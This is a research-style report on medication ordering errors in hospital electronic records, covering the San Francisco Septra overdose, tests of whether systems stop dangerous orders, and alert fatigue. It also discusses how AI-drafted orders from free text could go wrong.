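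Reviewers judged two-thirds of the orders stopped within 45 minutes, and 55% of all orders stopped within two hours, to be inappropriate, for example because the drug or dose was wrong. Cancellation is therefore a useful but imperfect measure of error. A correct order may be cancelled because the patient refuses a tablet or a test result changes the plan. The method also misses errors that nobody notices.

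Doctors caught many of the errors themselves, but nurses, pharmacists and other doctors often prompted the change. In these cases, someone nearby had the right information within the hour. This suggests that asking doctors a question when they placed the order could have elicited some of that information, at least where they already knew the answer. A question would have helped less where the doctor needed a pharmacist to point out an interaction.

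Another research team later used records alone, without interviews, and found 147 errors among 305 rapidly cancelled orders. Duplicates were the most common kind. Staff had voluntarily reported none of the errors, much as Norman's office workers kept quiet about pressing the wrong key.

### Whether software accepts known errors

A larger American project examined whether current systems would stop errors that hospitals had already reported. It started with 63,040 reports to a national database in which staff had named order entry as a contributing factor (Slight, Eguale, Amato and colleagues, 2015, *The vulnerabilities of computerized physician order entry systems*). These made up about 6% of the 1.04 million medication errors reported between 2003 and early 2010.

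Pharmacists on Gordon Schiff's project read 10,060 of the reports, including all 191 in which a patient was harmed. Common problems included missing or wrong instructions, wrong doses and bad scheduling. The causes included inexperience with the software, menu errors, ignored alerts, and free-text comments that confused readers. For half of the reports, the pharmacists couldn't tell what part the software had played.

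The team then turned recurring errors into test orders and tried them on 13 systems at 16 sites. Clinicians with at least a year's experience of each system entered the orders for invented patients. They knew the orders were wrong but were told to enter them anyway, using their usual methods. The test therefore measured which wrong orders the software would stop.

The systems accepted 298 of 375 wrong orders, or 79.5%. A hundred went through with no warning or extra step, and about another hundred needed only a minor workaround, such as changing a default dose. Only about a quarter of the orders triggered a warning about the actual error, and users could ignore or easily dismiss most of those warnings.

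In three-quarters of attempts, the systems accepted an order for 60 mL of insulin instead of 60 units. Standard insulin contains 100 units per mL, so the order was for 6,000 units. In more than a third of attempts, they gave no specific warning about a thousandfold overdose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, which results from confusing milligrams with micrograms. One system showed no alerts at all because staff had turned them off for an upgrade several months earlier and nobody had noticed they were still off.

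The testers also entered a few correct but complicated orders, such as a steroid dose that falls over several days, and had difficulty with 40 of 72. The same software had let most of the dangerous orders through. People learn to use workarounds when software obstructs legitimate orders in this way. PSNet's *The vulnerabilities of computerized physician order entry systems* notes that the testers also met a confusing mixture of critical and irrelevant alerts.

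The 79.5% doesn't measure how often errors occur in practice, because the team chose orders that had already caused trouble, and no pharmacist reviewed them. But it weakens the argument that clinicians mainly need to learn the software better. These users knew the software and what was wrong with the orders, and most systems let them enter the orders with little difficulty. A tired doctor who placed the same order by accident would have had no more protection.

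The reports are at least 16 years old, but more recent evidence suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, 34 of 120 test orders placed in the usual way contained errors. Gupta (2026) describes the 2024 death of a two-year-old who received an overdose of potassium phosphate after a hospital missed a decimal point. A single case can't establish how often such errors occur, but it shows that a wrong number can still get through every check in a modern hospital.

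### The San Francisco overdose

The best-documented example happened in 2013 at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine there, later described it in *The Digital Doctor*. The patient, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disorder, had come in for a colonoscopy. He took Septra, a common antibiotic, and should have had one 160 mg tablet that evening.

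Doctors calculate many children's doses by weight, in milligrams per kilogram, and give others as a fixed amount. *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015) describes a case in which the order screen allowed both. A pharmacist asked a resident to change an order to 160 mg. The original order was in mg/kg, and the hospital had set up the software to keep whichever unit the doctor had last used. The resident typed 160, meaning the total dose in milligrams, and the system recorded 160 mg/kg.

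The boy received 38.5 tablets, which implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg:

- intended: 160 mg, or 1 tablet
- ordered: 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg
- dispensed: 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The resident typed the strength of one tablet into a box that multiplied it by the patient's weight, so the order was for as many tablets as the patient weighed in kilograms. The correct entry would have been about 4.2 mg/kg.

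Several people and machines then had a chance to stop the dose.

| Check | Why it failed | Who could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| The unit on the order screen | It stayed at mg/kg from the previous entry | The resident, by reading the unit; the hospital, by requiring a fresh choice |
| Alerts | The system had many, and clinicians often overrode them | The resident or the pharmacist |
| The pharmacist's review | The corrected order went through with the wrong unit | The pharmacist, by comparing the total with the 160 mg just requested |
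| Dispensing | A robot prepared the order in place of a pharmacist | A person counting the tablets, or a limit on tablets per dose |
| The nurse's judgement | The nurse doubted the dose but was new to the ward, and the head nurse was busy | The nurse or the head nurse, with a telephone call to the pharmacy |
| The barcode scan | It confirmed the dose on the order | Nobody, because the order itself was wrong |
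| The patient and his mother | She had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure | Either of them, if someone had told them to expect one tablet |

GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) describes how a nurse wondered whether a boy was in a research study, then unwrapped his tablets one by one, filling half a cup. The boy later felt numb and confused and had a major seizure, but he recovered.

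The resident and the pharmacist had just discussed the dose and both knew the right one, so a course on antibiotics would not have helped. A habit of typing "mg" after every number might have helped, but the form had a separate box for the unit, which was already filled in. The original intention was clear, and the request was precise by ordinary standards, since a colleague would understand "160 milligrams".

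The later checks were also less independent than they looked. If three checks each miss one error in ten and fail independently, only one error in 1,000 gets past all of them. But the robot and the barcode scanner took the dose from the same order, so they were bound to match it, and the scan seems to have made the nurse less likely to object. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) observes that staff gave the dose because of the instruction in the record. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* reports Wachter's explanation: "We assume the computer is right".

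The question "160 mg (1 tablet) or 160 mg per kg (38.5 tablets)?" would probably have prevented the overdose, and the resident could have answered it in two seconds. Even without a question, displaying "38.5 tablets" in large type beside the dose would have shown everyone an obviously absurd figure, whereas "160 mg/kg" looks wrong only to someone who reads the unit and knows the drug.

### What would fix each kind of error

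The table sorts these errors by the change most likely to prevent them. Some could reasonably go in more than one group.

| What goes wrong | Most promising fix | What the fix would do |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor doesn't reduce enoxaparin for a patient with failing kidneys | Training | Teach the doctor which drugs depend on kidney function |
| A doctor takes the pharmacy's 10 mg unit for the usual dose | Better display | Show the recommended dose and label the stock separately |
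| A doctor enters "tomorrow" just after midnight | Better display | Show the day, date and hours until the first dose |
| A doctor types 160 and the system keeps mg/kg | Required field | Leave the unit blank until the doctor chooses it |
| A doctor picks the neighbouring drug on a list | Required field | Ask for the reason, and reject drugs that don't fit it |
| A doctor adds a new schedule and leaves the old one running | Question | "Replace the current order, or give both?" |
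| Changing baclofen from tablets to liquid also changes the dose | Question | "Keep 10 mg once a day?" |
| The first antibiotic dose waits until midnight | Question | "Give the first dose now?" |

A required field works best when the missing fact matters every time, as the unit does, while a question is better when the fact matters only sometimes. For example, most new orders don't replace an old one, so a compulsory "replace or add?" box would waste time on nearly all of them. The software can instead save the question for when the same drug is already on the list. A better display doesn't interrupt anyone, but it works only if the doctor looks at it.

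Training matters more than its single appearance in the table suggests. Researchers who look for software faults naturally find those, and a doctor who is wrong about a dose may never learn of it and so can't mention it in an interview. In the prescriptions for children, wrong choices of drug or dose made up 46% of the errors that remained after the switch to order entry. Some of those may have come from misleading screens, but many presumably came from gaps in knowledge.

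Knowledge errors and software errors therefore both seem to be common, and they overlap a good deal. Either more experience or a better screen would have kept the doctor from being misled by the 10 mg on the stock display. Where a single software change can protect both experienced and inexperienced doctors, it makes sense to start there, because the hospital would otherwise have to train every new doctor to avoid a trap it could remove.

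### From forms to free text

Language models that accept orders in ordinary language would remove some of these problems. A doctor who writes "increase it from every eight hours to every six" has said that the new schedule replaces the old one. The Pennsylvania form had no way to record this and split the change into two tasks, one of which doctors forgot. A model can also search 20 screens of drugs much faster than a doctor can. In Koppel and colleagues' survey, 92% of the doctors had found the system too inflexible for some of their orders, a problem that free text should largely solve.

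But free text brings back ambiguities that forms were supposed to eliminate. PSNet's *Medication Overdose* describes the death in 1994 of Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the *Boston Globe*. Her doctor wrote an order for cyclophosphamide, a chemotherapy drug, as "4g/sq m over four days". The doctor meant a total of 4 grams per square metre of body surface, or 1 gram per square metre each day. The staff read it as 4 grams per square metre each day, a total of 16. A form with separate boxes for the daily dose and the number of days would have made that reading much less likely. A language model given the same order could make the same fatal mistake.

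There is a little direct evidence that structure helps. One of the studies that Devin and colleagues reviewed found more errors in electronic prescriptions that doctors typed as free text than in those they chose from a list. That study dates from 2002, when the software could not interpret the text, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would get an order wrong. Most of the numbers in this literature have the same limitation. The 22 risks came from one old product, and a model has no menu where a doctor could select the neighbouring line by mistake.

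However, the old errors could return after the doctor stops typing. Most hospitals will still need the order in a structured form for the pharmacy, the robot and the barcode scanner, so someone or something has to turn "160 of Septra" into a drug, a number and a unit. If the model does this, it can pick the wrong drug from the catalogue, or carry over mg/kg from earlier in the conversation, much as the San Francisco software did. The doctor may not see this happen, whereas the resident at least had the unit on the screen.

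A finished order also looks the same whether a doctor or a model filled it in, so the later checks would have the same weakness. A barcode scanner can confirm that a tablet matches the order but not that the order matches what the doctor meant. Designers would do well to keep the doctor's original words beside the structured order, so the pharmacist can compare "160 mg" with "38.5 tablets".

The methods apply to AI-drafted orders better than the numbers do. A hospital could type the project's test orders into a language model in several phrasings, including insulin in millilitres and levothyroxine at a thousand times the dose. It could also track how often doctors cancel an AI-drafted order within 45 minutes, and how often they correct a draft before signing. A correction to the frequency, for example, would show that the model had guessed the frequency wrong. Corrections wouldn't reveal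 wrong guesses that doctors signed without noticing, so pharmacists would still need to review a random sample of unchanged orders.

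## Usability studies that compare the same tasks across software

Koppel and colleagues studied one hospital with one order entry system, so they couldn't tell how its doctors would have performed on different software. Other researchers have given similar clinicians the same task on different systems. If errors came mainly from users, error rates should be about the same on every system. Large differences would suggest that the cause was the software or something else about the hospital. Similar rates wouldn't rule out the software as a cause, because different products can have the same fault.

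### Six tasks in four emergency departments

Ratwani, Savage and colleagues (2018), in *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records*, recruited 12 to 15 emergency physicians at each of four health systems, two using Epic and two using Cerner. The physicians worked through scripted scenarios while the researchers recorded their keystrokes, clicks and screens. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the four sites.

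| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 16.7% | 25% |
| MRI scan | 0% | 10% |
| Lactate blood test | 0% | 14.3% |
| Tylenol (paracetamol) | 0% | 30% |
| Steroid dose that falls over several days | 16.7% | 50% |

On some tasks the sites differed ninefold in average time and eightfold in clicks. One imaging order took an average of eight clicks at one site and 31 at another, according to *Study finds huge variability in task completion efficiency and accuracy*, from NC TraCS, a research institute at the University of North Carolina.

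Hospitals that had bought the same product also got very different results. *62 clicks to order Tylenol?*, from the American Medical Association, which commissioned the study, attributes much of this to local choices. A vendor can customise a product for one buyer, who then chooses among its built-in settings. Both vendors had tested their products on users and obtained federal certification, but doctors don't use the version that the certifiers saw.

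The error rates are less reliable than the times and clicks because few physicians took part. The steroid error rates are consistent with 2 errors among 12 physicians at the best site and 6 among 12 at the worst. If those two sites were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Comparing the best and worst of four sites makes a large gap even more likely.

Even at the best site, doctors got the steroid order wrong one time in six. Experienced users in the test of 13 systems also had trouble entering orders like this one, so both products may handle them badly, although the doctors may have been careless.

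### What it costs to give a reason

One MRI order shows how software can discourage a precise request. In *Variation in Electronic Health Record Workflow Patterns*, physicians at the same four health systems heard about a 37-year-old with severe back pain and weak, numb legs, and had to order scans of three sections of the spine to look for spinal cord compression. Writing "cord compression" on the order helps the radiologist decide which scan to read first, which matters because delay can do permanent harm.

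Every physician had just heard the reason for the scans, but the number of steps needed to order them and give the reason depended on the software. At one site, a physician could order all three scans together and give the reason once, in two steps. At another, physicians ordered the scans separately and gave the reason once for all three, in four steps. At the other two sites, each scan needed its own order and its own reason, for a total of six steps.

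Of the 12 physicians who used the two-step route, 8 placed the correct order with the correct reason, compared with 7 of the 34 others with usable recordings. (The abstract gives the second group as 43, which includes nine physicians whose recordings failed.) The two-step route took about 30 seconds on average, and the longer routes took 73.

Most of the remaining orders probably weren't dangerous. The researchers didn't count an order as fully correct if it gave "back pain" as the reason, or if the physician typed the reason into a box the radiologist might not read. Ratwani and colleagues reported error rates of 10% or less on what appears to be the same task. An order with a vague reason is underspecified but not wrong, so ordinary error counts can miss the problem almost entirely.

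The site labels suggest that each vendor had one customer with a shorter route through the task and one without. If so, both products could support a shorter route, but two hospitals hadn't set one up, so training couldn't have taught their physicians to use it.

However, everyone who used the two-step route worked at the same hospital, which may also have trained its doctors better, and the researchers had no data on training. Individual differences mattered too, since four physicians did not succeed on the easy route and seven succeeded on the harder ones.

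Garabedian and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same clinicians on their usual system and on a prototype that started from the diagnosis. The clinicians made far fewer errors on the prototype. Twenty-seven of the 32 had used their usual system for at least two years, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the difference. The prototype's head start on the test cases may explain part of it.

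### Why few safety reports blame the software

Judging by hospitals' safety reports, badly designed software seems to rarely hurt anyone. Howe, Ratwani and colleagues (2018) searched 1.735 million reports from 2013 to 2016, most of them from Pennsylvania. According to *Study links EHR usability issues to patient harm* (Becker's Hospital Review), 1,956 reports named a vendor or product as a possible contributor to harm, and 557 explicitly suggested that poor usability had contributed. Those 557 were about 0.03% of all the reports searched.

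This figure is a share of reports, so it can't show how many patients were harmed or how many orders led to harm. Hospital staff chose what to report, and the researchers counted only reports that named a major vendor or product, as Healthcare Innovation's *Study Links EHR Usability Issues to Potential Patient Harm* (2018) explains. If a nurse had accurately written "resident ordered the wrong dose" after the San Francisco overdose, the search would have missed the report. The total also covers every kind of safety event, including many that presumably had nothing to do with computers.

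Other ways of counting give very different shares. *Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles* cites one study of 9,000 pediatric safety reports, in which usability accounted for more than a third of medication errors, and another that linked usability to 97% of 1,508 medication errors involving health technology. The second study defined usability to include data entry, workflow and alerts, which cover most of what can go wrong on an order screen. None of these percentages measures how often a doctor using a given system will make an error.

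### Testing the software with dangerous orders

The Leapfrog Group, which surveys US hospitals about safety and publishes the results, runs a national test that does not rely on reports. A clinician enters dangerous orders for invented patients and records whether the hospital's own system warns about each order or blocks it. Nearly all these orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes some harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose systems raise too many alerts on them.

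*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average hospital's system caught 53.9% of the dangerous orders in a voluntary test in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018, still missing about a third. The true national average was likely lower, because hospitals that volunteer probably care more about safety.

The systems caught 98.4% of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33.2% of orders for drugs that were unsafe with the patient's diagnosis. The second figure is a poor starting point for software meant to infer a weekly methotrexate order from an arthritis diagnosis.

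The choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores. Each of the nine leading vendors had at least one customer with a perfect score, so a hospital could do well with any of them.

Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested local settings more directly. They ran the test on Medi-Span, a commercial drug database that supplies the rules behind many alerts, with every alert switched on. They compared the results with those of hospitals using the same database.

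| Type of dangerous order | Caught with all alerts on | Caught by the average hospital, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic | 100% | 96.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route, such as injection into the wrong place | 50% | 95.3% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |

Hospitals had evidently switched off or never connected many of the checks. In some cases the record also lacked information a check needed. For example, most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date, so a warning about harm to the fetus may never appear.

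The 94% isn't a sensible target, because a doctor with every possible alert switched on would see many pointless ones. Hospitals also did far better than the database at catching wrong routes. One likely reason is that some hospitals remove the dangerous option from the order screen. They let doctors order vincristine, a chemotherapy drug that is usually fatal if injected into the spinal fluid, only for intravenous use.

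Two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span and benefits if hospitals' settings get the blame. Co and colleagues also cite preliminary data from 2024, which a team without those two researchers collected. Scores ranged from 26% to 89% among 16 hospitals with the same health record software and drug database, and from 69% to 93% in another such group of 17. These ranges are the strongest evidence here that safety doesn't depend on the product alone.

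Co and colleagues also estimate that the health record vendor explained just 0.1% of the variation among 358 hospitals. That figure deserves less weight because 77% of the hospitals used the same vendor, which limited how much variation vendor differences could explain. Some of the remaining variation must come from chance and from how carefully each hospital took the test, rather than from settings.

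The average score has since risen to roughly 75%. Co and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each 5-point increase was associated with 43% fewer preventable drug injuries. Higher scores probably don't explain the whole difference, because hospitals that score well probably do other things well too. If higher scores did explain it all, the improvement between 2009 and 2018 would have cut such injuries by nearly three-quarters, which is hard to believe.

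### Satisfaction and safety

Surveys of physicians are cheaper than any of these tests. *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load* (Melnick, Harry and colleagues, 2020) used them to study how perceived usability relates to workload and burnout. *Association of Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability With Patient Interactions* (Melnick, Sinsky and colleagues, 2020) looked at how it relates to time with patients and life outside work. These outcomes matter in themselves, and an exhausted doctor presumably makes more slips, but none of them measures the number of wrong orders.

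Newer surveys in Switzerland covered safety. In *EMR usability and patient safety*, only 40% of hospital physicians agreed that their record system helps prevent errors, and nearly two-thirds said its inefficiency wastes their time every day. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, published in 2026, nearly a quarter of physicians reported a safety incident involving the record within four weeks. Physicians can only report incidents they notice, and they may blame the software for some of their own slips.

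The best case for blaming users, or at least their training, comes from the Arch Collaborative, a group of hospitals that survey their clinicians about their record systems. In 2019, Longhurst and colleagues used its large survey to show that satisfaction with the same software varies with the quality of local training. If clinicians at one hospital are much happier than those at another using the same product, the product can't be the whole explanation. But clinicians who like the software may well rate their training more kindly, and satisfaction isn't the same as accuracy.

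*Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) tested whether user experience and safety go together. It matched the Arch responses of 5,689 physicians at 112 hospitals with those hospitals' scores on the Leapfrog test. A rating one point higher on the five-point scale went with a safety score 1.1 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.6), so the link is probably real, but it is tiny. The difference between the worst and best possible ratings would correspond to 4.4 points, while the hospitals' scores ranged from about 30% to 97%. Hospitals in the Northeast scored 14.5 points higher than those in the central US.

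Physicians may be good judges of whether a system is tiresome but have little idea what it fails to catch, because a missing alert doesn't annoy anyone. The systems they liked better did slightly worse at checking drugs against laboratory results. The Leapfrog test measures how software responds to a wrong order, so this comparison can't show whether physicians who are happier with their software enter fewer wrong orders.

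### What training has changed

Users of the same software work at different speeds. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use With Physician Fatigue and Efficiency* reports a simulation in which physicians took an average of 35 minutes to work through the same cases, but one took about 73. Better training might help the slower physicians.

However, most studies of training in health records measure something other than errors. *I didn't know you could do that* (2021) describes a two-day course at six community health centres. Three months later, 80% of survey respondents said the course had changed their daily use of the record at least somewhat. *The Impact of Training on Electronic Health Records Related Knowledge* (2023) measured knowledge, practical competence and satisfaction. *Association Between Proficiency and Efficiency in Electronic Health Records Among Pediatricians* states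 that the researchers collected no data on user errors.

DiAngi, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic health record (EHR) training program identifies a new tool*, gave extra training to clinicians who had already used their EHR for 20 months. Afterwards, the clinicians said they knew its time-saving tools better, and they had doubled the number of entries on their preference lists, which hold a user's own ready-made orders. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of this the training caused.

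The preference lists also make it harder to separate training users from writing requests in advance. A doctor who saves "methotrexate 15 mg once weekly" after a course has learned something, but on the next busy shift the saved order supplies the frequency. A hospital could have put the same order on everyone's list. A team of physicians at one US health system improved the lists for 200 common drugs and saved an estimated 103 hours a year, according to Medical Economics' *IT leaders talk about EHRs as a factor to reduce burnout* (2026).

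### Separating the product, the settings and the user

Each kind of comparison leaves a different set of explanations open.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with different products | The task | The product, its settings, the training or the doctors |
| Hospitals with the same product | The task and the product | The settings, the training or the doctors |
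| The same doctors on two systems | The doctors | The product, its settings or familiarity |
| Dangerous orders entered at many hospitals | The kinds of order | The product, its settings or the way the hospital ran the test |
| The same doctors before and after a course | The doctors and, usually, the software | The course, practice or anything else that changed |

These studies make it hard to argue that users are the main source of the differences between hospitals. The Leapfrog scores barely depend on users' skill, and Garabedian's clinicians made far fewer errors when only the software changed. There is also good reason to blame local settings more than the product, though hospitals that choose their settings carefully may well also train their staff carefully.

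Scripted tasks tend to understate how many errors come from users. The physicians ordering the MRI scans already knew which scans to order and why. They could still make a slip, but the script left little opportunity for a mistake, such as failing to suspect cord compression. Garabedian's clinicians had to choose the drug themselves, which is closer to ordinary practice.

A randomised trial could separate the effects of training and software. Researchers could assign half the doctors to extra training and, independently, half to a redesigned order screen, then count wrong orders in all four groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 30% to 20%, they would need about 580 orders, with 290 on each side of each comparison. At eight orders per doctor, that is about 73 doctors, and somewhat more because one doctor's errors tend to resemble each other. Ratwani and colleagues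 had 12 to 15 doctors at each site, enough to detect only a very large difference in error rates, such as 17% against 67%.

Hospitals adding AI to their records risk measuring the wrong things again. Medical Economics reports that Epic's tool for drafting replies to patients saved 28 to 40 seconds per message and received 65% positive feedback. Those figures don't measure whether the drafts correctly interpreted what patients meant. Co and colleagues expect AI tools to vary even more between hospitals than ordinary alerts do, because local data differ and performance can drift. They recommend testing the tools in each hospital at least once a year.

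Such a test should include incomplete requests. Several hospitals could load the same invented arthritis patient into their records, type "methotrexate 15 mg", and note whether the AI drafts a weekly order, drafts a daily one or asks how often the dose should be taken. If hospitals using the same model got different results, the typist couldn't be to blame. The most likely causes would be the hospital's standing prompt and the parts of the record that the model could read.

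## Alert fatigue and the cost of being asked

An AI model that asks a doctor "Weekly or daily?" interrupts the doctor, much as a drug alert does. Hospitals have only a short record of how doctors treat questions from AI, but decades of data on alerts show that clinicians override most of them, as they often did at the San Francisco hospital before the Septra overdose. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many alerts, most of them unhelpful, pay less attention to all of them, including the few that matter.

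### Why most alerts are false alarms

When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* cites studies in which clinicians placed more than 99.9% of orders for the correct patient. Suppose another dangerous error is about as rare, occurring in 10 of every 10,000 orders, and the software catches nine of the 10. The number of false alarms depends on how often the software flags a correct order.

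| Correct orders that trigger an alert | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

If *r* is the error rate, *s* the share of errors that the software catches and *f* the share of correct orders that trigger an alert, then:

share of true alarms = *r* × *s* ÷ (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

Real systems seem to be near the middle row or worse. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other ten, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or it didn't matter for that patient. Pharmaceutical Press describes a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered alerts. The alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, or about one for every 700 prescriptions, and only 49 of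 these were potentially serious.

A doctor who dismisses all 109 alerts in the middle row without reading them is right 100 times. Dismissing alerts therefore becomes a habit, and a fairly reasonable one. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts as people do to other alarms, about as often as a response is needed. But a doctor who responds to one alert in 12, chosen without reading them, will catch only about one error in 12.

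### How many overrides are justified

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Override rates look much the same nearly 20 years later. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reported an average override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts, which warn that two drugs may be harmful together.

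Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may plan to monitor the risk with blood tests. In one of the studies that van der Sijs describes, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. In another, on doses for patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 48% of the correct alerts.

Doctors also ignore some kinds of alerts more than others. At one teaching hospital in the review, they overrode 93% of minor interaction alerts but only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses. If they had dismissed alerts purely out of habit, they would have overridden both kinds at about the same rate.

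*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of which had pharmacists or physicians judge whether overrides were appropriate. Depending on the study, between 63% and 100% of allergy alert overrides were judged appropriate, compared with 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. The range for interaction alerts is so wide that reviewers in different studies must have used different standards or looked at very different alerts.

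Comparisons within one study are more useful. In an outpatient study in that review, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. An administrator who looked only at override rates would think the two kinds of alert worked equally badly, even though most of the allergy alerts were unnecessary and most of the kidney alerts were right.

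Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. A high override rate may reflect fatigue, or it may reflect bad alerts that doctors read and correctly reject. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately when an alert is new, and diagnosing fatigue only if that rate later falls and stays down.

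Few studies have tracked what happens to patients after clinicians override alerts. Van der Sijs found three, in which patients had adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of the studies also assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. The clinicians in Ancker's study typically received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none of them. If preventable adverse events followed 0.8% of those overrides, each clinician's patients would have about eight a year.

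### Repetition, workload and relevance

Ancker and colleagues tested what makes clinicians stop responding to alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was under 1%, too low to show much of a pattern.

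Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that a clinician would accept any given reminder. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

Workload didn't explain the pattern, since clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year accepted about as many reminders as their colleagues. But annual totals can't show whether a clinician ignores more reminders during a rushed hour, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. They also compared different clinicians instead of varying how many reminders each one received, so those who received the most may have had other reasons for not accepting them. The researchers adjusted only roughly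 for how ill the patients were.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that acceptance of a reminder falls the longer it is in use. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one was accepted less often after an early peak. It was for flu vaccination, and patients may have had the vaccine elsewhere by the end of the season. Six is a small number, though, and they cite a study of a different kind of alert, which invited doctors to enrol patients in a clinical trial. Responses to that alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

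The number of alerts may not be the main problem. In 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity, hoping that clinicians would pay more attention to the rest. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but the share of those orders that clinicians then withdrew rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. Acceptance stayed at 7.7% for orders that triggered only a duplicate alert, which warns that the patient is already on the drug, and fell slightly for allergy alerts.

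The duplicate alerts at Bayview were probably not worth much attention. They appeared whenever a patient had received the same drug in the past 24 hours, even for drugs that doctors commonly reorder several times a day. Reducing the number of other alerts doesn't make alerts like these more useful.

Doctors are much more likely to accept an alert when it gives them information they lack. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), with yearly rates between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the study's figures imply that they accepted 96% of the rest. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*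 found the same tendency with drug interaction alerts, where the odds of acceptance were 97% lower if the patient had already had the drug.

A patient can tolerate a risky drug for a year and then bleed, so prior use isn't always a good reason to ignore a warning. But these results suggest that an alert's relevance and novelty affect attention at least as much as the number of alerts.

### Ranking alerts by severity

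Hospitals can also make serious alerts look and behave differently from trivial ones. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and used hard stops for the most severe, while the other displayed them all the same way.

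| | Ranked by severity | All alike |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100% is unsurprising, because a hard stop left clinicians little choice but to comply. The 34% is more worrying, because clinicians at the other hospital went ahead with two-thirds of the most dangerous combinations. The moderately severe alerts make a fairer comparison, and the hospital that ranked its alerts did nearly three times as well on those. The study compared only two hospitals, so differences in their staff or patients could explain some of the gap.

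### Forcing people to pay attention

Hard stops avoid the problem of unread warnings because the user can't click past them. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a near hard stop, which their team had published in 2010. The trial involved nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert blocked orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic Septra, because the combination can cause bleeding. A clinician could get past the alert by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians about the risk, which was the existing practice.

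After 57% of the hard-stop alerts, the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes, compared with 13.5% of the equivalent orders in the control group. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

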